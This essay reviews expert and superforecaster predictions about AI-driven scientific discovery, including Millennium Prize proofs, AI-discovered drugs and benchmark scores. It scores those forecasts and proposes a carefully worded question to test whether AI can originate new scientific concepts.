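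One question was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by each of three dates. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since 2000. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had a recognised solution.

| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
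| Middle half of the experts | 3–20% | 10–50% | 30–81% |

Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, with a median of 20.5% for 2030 against the experts' 20.4%.

The 2030 figure is close to what the historical rate alone would suggest. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, so even without any help from AI, the chance of at least one more in the 5.3 years to the end of 2030 is 1 − e^(−0.04 × 5.3), or 19%. The same calculation gives 46% for 2040. The median expert therefore expected AI to make little difference by 2030 and a moderate one by 2040.

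Experts who gave high odds often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low odds often argued that the problems need new concepts that current AI cannot form.

The panel also predicted what share of the sales of newly approved American drugs would come from drugs that AI had discovered. The median expert expected 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. On this question the superforecasters were much more optimistic, with a median of 45% for 2040, while the public expected 15%. But the superforecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 15% to 70%.

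These forecasts are not due yet, and the definition may cause problems when they are. A drug counts only if its developers relied on AI capabilities from after 2022. Zasocitinib and rentosertib, the two best-known candidates for the first AI-designed drug, would probably not count because both were in human trials by early 2022. Sales also depend heavily on a few very successful drugs, so one of them could push the figure far above the forecast in a year when AI had contributed little else.

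A broader question described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, nearly all real breakthroughs still come from human-run laboratories. In the moderate one, automated laboratories improve solar cells and fusion components but invent nothing revolutionary. In the rapid one, AI systems do years of research in days, weeks or months and produce new cancer cures. Murphy and colleagues report average answers of 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

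They describe these figures as the chances of each scenario, but the panelists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030. An expert who felt sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, should have answered 25% for rapid. The scenarios also include novels, housework and driverless taxis, so readers will not learn much about discovery from a vote for one.

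### Scoring the Millennium Prize forecasts

AI produced proofs for two Millennium problems in 2026, one in September and one in November, but these may not count as solutions in the forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave a probability of 2% for 2027, well below the median expert's forecast. His probabilities of 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 were well above the median expert's.

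Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) confirms that the same rules apply to Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Neither result can be recognized before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The 2030 question could resolve either way, because the award for the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after the proof was published.

The institute scores such forecasts by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe.

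| Outcome | Median expert's score | Mayland's score |
|---|---|---|
| No recognised solution by 2027 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Recognised solution by 2030 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| No recognised solution by 2030 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

If the Clay Institute takes its time, the median expert will get the better score for 2030, although Mayland judged the mathematics better.

People may also disagree about whether the AI "substantially assisted". Its part must be something that, in the view of five specialists, "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Alpöge's own account supports the view that Claude's part meets this test. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he warned that his summary of that part of the argument "might make zero sense". Alessandro Masullo's rival proof, if correct, would be evidence against that view.

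The experts were too cautious. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving such a problem within about five years, and it took one year. That result alone would not show that they had judged badly, but forecasters elsewhere made similar estimates. In the summer of 2025, traders in the play-money market *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put 31% on the years 2025 to 2029, with a central date in 2034. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users answering a question posed by isinlor (2020) put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem at 38% in November 2025.

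A stricter Metaculus forecast, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work by itself and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed paper. In June 2026 the median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035, slightly later than it had been a year before. The Riemann proof would not qualify, because Alpöge steered Claude. OpenAI's fluid-flow proof might qualify once a journal publishes it, although people chose the problem.

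According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set its new model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September and announced its Navier-Stokes proof a week later. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the researcher Noam Brown.

### Benchmark forecasts that were too low

The panel made a similar mistake about test scores. In November and December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked it about AI research, including how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. The institute concluded that its median expert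 was substantially underestimating progress.

That score was less impressive than it sounds, because the test had only 15 hard problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post noted that earlier models together had already solved three of them. But the institute had found the same error before. Its September 2025 paper reported that both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The median expert also expected AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and an AI nearly completed the hardest tier in September 2026.

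By the spring of 2026, the experts expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

All these errors concern mathematics, programming and exam questions, where a computer can quickly check an answer. They are a good reason to raise the panel's odds on the next mathematical problem, but a much weaker reason to raise its forecast for drugs, because drug development depends on trials as well as intelligence.

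### Nobel-worthy discoveries and faster progress

In 2016 the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, now head of Sony AI, set the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build, by 2050, an AI system that makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The system must work "fully or highly autonomously", from choosing the question to analysing the data. It need not win the prize, for which only people and organisations are eligible.

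Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* collected other dates in October 2025. Ross King of the University of Cambridge, who helps organise the challenge, thinks AI will almost certainly become good enough to win a Nobel, but doesn't know whether this will take 10 years or 50. His range, 2035 to 2075, extends well before and well after Kitano's date. Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse expects a Nobel-worthy discovery by AI "by 2030 at the latest", probably in materials or in diseases such as Alzheimer's. His forecast is the most useful of these because it can be checked soonest, though someone will still have to judge whether a discovery deserves the prize.

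Sceptics in the same article point to how often AI fails at whole projects. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents. The agents completed individual research tasks about 70% of the time but whole projects only 1% of the time. If a project is a chain of 13 separate tasks, the two rates are consistent, because 0.7^13 is about 1%. By the same arithmetic, an agent that completed 95% of its tasks would finish the whole project about half the time.

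The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions and then grades them. Its *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* records a miss for the 2023 prediction that self-improving agents would far outdo existing systems in a complex environment. The report scored a hit with its 2024 prediction that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept an AI-written paper. Including workshops made this prediction much easier to meet, since workshops accept more papers.

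One forecast from 2025 was that an AI agent would make a meaningful discovery, from hypothesis to paper, with grading due in October 2026. People could choose the broad field but not supply the central idea, and the strongest evidence would be independent confirmation. Anthropic's enzyme system was probably the best candidate from the natural sciences, but it fell short of that standard because nobody knew what the enzyme did and a group in Copenhagen disputed who had found it.

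AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about the pace of technology as a whole. It asked them to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the chance that global technological improvement would then become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. In both 2016 and 2022, the median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Most of these researchers therefore rejected both the view that discovery would be instant and the view that there would be hardly any. Nobody can score these forecasts until such machines exist, and even then somebody would have to choose a measure of technological improvement.

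### What both camps got wrong

Optimists have long promised that computers would make discoveries. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the creators of Logic Theorist, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The first good candidate for such a theorem came in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s.

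Hassabis's promise came much closer. He gave Google DeepMind a year to a year and a half, which ran out in July 2026. Traders in the play-money market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* at one point gave his team only a 22% chance. His team missed the deadline, but OpenAI announced its proof two months later, so his timing was nearly right for the field as a whole.

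| Forecast | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years | Simon, 1957 | Too optimistic by about 29 years |
| AI will solve a Millennium problem before July 2025 (1% chance) | Metaculus users | Right to doubt it |
| Google DeepMind will solve one within 18 months | Hassabis, January 2025 | Missed, but a rival succeeded two months later |
| AI is very far from contributing seriously to these problems | Clay Institute's president, June 2025 | Too pessimistic within 15 months |
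| AI will score 14% on hard programming problems in 2026 | Median expert, late 2025 | Too pessimistic; at least 33% |
| Claude's current methods will not prove the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic, August 2026 | Too pessimistic within three months |

The 1% comes from *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa that 73 people answered.

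Since 2025, the larger errors have been in sceptical forecasts, but the table has no entries from biology, chemistry or physics. Optimists have mostly given later dates for those fields, so their forecasts there have not yet been tested.

Even a clear success may not mean what people expected. Understanding AI reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by writing that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The same article suggests that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. If so, the proof would be a poor guide to what AI can discover in other fields.

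### Exploratory engineering

Another way to forecast is to study the technology itself. In exploratory engineering, someone works out from known physics whether and how people could build a thing that nobody can build yet. In its essay of July 2026, Epoch AI proposes combining this with explicit assumptions about AI, in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards.
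2. Fix the assumptions about AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did the physical part of this for space travel in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. His equation gives a rocket's final speed *v* from the speed *u* of its exhaust, its mass *M* at launch and its mass *m* after burning its fuel:

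v = u ln(M/m)

Escaping the Earth requires a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. Gunpowder exhaust moves at roughly 1 kilometre per second, so getting one tonne to escape would require a launch mass of e^11.2, or about 73,000, tonnes, even without air resistance. Exhaust from liquid hydrogen and oxygen moves at about 4.4 kilometres per second, which cuts the launch mass to about 13 tonnes. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which kind of fuel would work long before anyone built the engine.

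Arthur C. Clarke worked out a system of communications satellites about 19 years before engineers achieved it. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes a day to orbit the Earth, so it stays over the same spot, and three of them can cover nearly the whole world. He was right about the orbit, but he imagined large stations with crews aboard.

Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples because they worked, and that the record might look much worse if we could see every failed attempt. Some attempts remain unresolved, such as the detailed designs for molecular machines that K. Eric Drexler published in 1992, which nobody has built or shown to be impossible. Even when a design is sound, we can't tell from it when anyone will build it, since Tsiolkovsky's equation would have been just as correct if nobody had ever paid for a rocket.

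Epoch AI found only one public example that includes assumptions about AI. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and calculated that it could double in size within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year.

A simple energy budget shows what this would require. A panel rated at one kilowatt produces about 0.2 kilowatts on average, or 134 kilowatt-hours in four weeks. If the panels had to power their own expansion, the robots would have to mine the materials for each new panel, manufacture it and install it using less energy than that. Today's panels take around a year to generate the energy used to make them, so the new design could use only about a thirteenth as much. Sceptics can therefore dispute a specific number instead of arguing about superintelligence in general.

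The method also partly avoids the problem of predicting a mind better than one's own. Epoch AI suggests imagining a billion AI systems that match the best human experts. If these systems could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If not, the two sides at least know which extra ability they disagree about. But nobody can apply the method to a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

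### A question that could separate the camps

A forecast about new concepts has to describe the evidence for one without saying what the concept is. This question tries to do that:

*By 31 December 2035, will an AI system have proposed a new scientific concept that experiments have confirmed and independent researchers have adopted?*

It resolves as "yes" only if all four conditions hold:

1. **Novelty.** The concept is a cause, entity or quantity that no earlier publication describes, and it predicts a result that accepted theory does not. Seven specialists, named when the question opens, decide by majority.
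2. **Origin.** Before anyone tests the prediction, the developer deposits a complete, dated record of what the system and the people working with it wrote. People may supply a field, papers and data, but nothing they wrote contains the concept. If the record is missing, the answer is "no".
3. **Confirmation.** Two laboratories with no financial ties to the developer observe the predicted result.
4. **Adoption.** Ten research groups with no ties to the developer or to one another publish new experiments or calculations that depend on the concept. People chose those projects.

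Each condition closes an escape route that looser wording would leave open.

| Looser wording | How an optimist could escape | How a sceptic could escape |
|---|---|---|
| "A major discovery" | Count a new enzyme of unknown function | Call any result minor |
| "With the help of AI" | Count a system that completed a person's idea | Credit the person who typed the prompt |
| "Confirmed" | Accept a simulation or the developer's own test | Keep asking for one more replication |
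| "Widely cited" | Count papers that AI systems wrote | Dismiss the citations as fashion |

A second question, with an earlier date, would help to show why the answer was "no". Forecasters could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2029, a concept will have met the first two conditions and an independent laboratory will have started to test it. Someone who expects experiments to limit the pace of discovery might say 80% for 2029 but only 25% for 2035. Someone who thinks machines cannot originate ideas might say 5% and 3%, while an optimist might say 90% and 80%.

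With these invented numbers, the optimist gives a "yes" in 2035 about 27 times the probability given by a sceptic who thinks machines cannot originate ideas. That sceptic gives a "no" only about five times the probability the optimist does. Neither question could distinguish this sceptic from one who thinks little is left to find, because both sceptics would expect a "no" to each question.

The novelty condition is the hardest to write because historians can find a forerunner for almost any idea. A sceptic could have denied that special relativity was new, for example, because Hendrik Lorentz had already published similar equations. The specialists therefore need a narrower test, such as whether an expert who had read the earlier paper would have made the same prediction.
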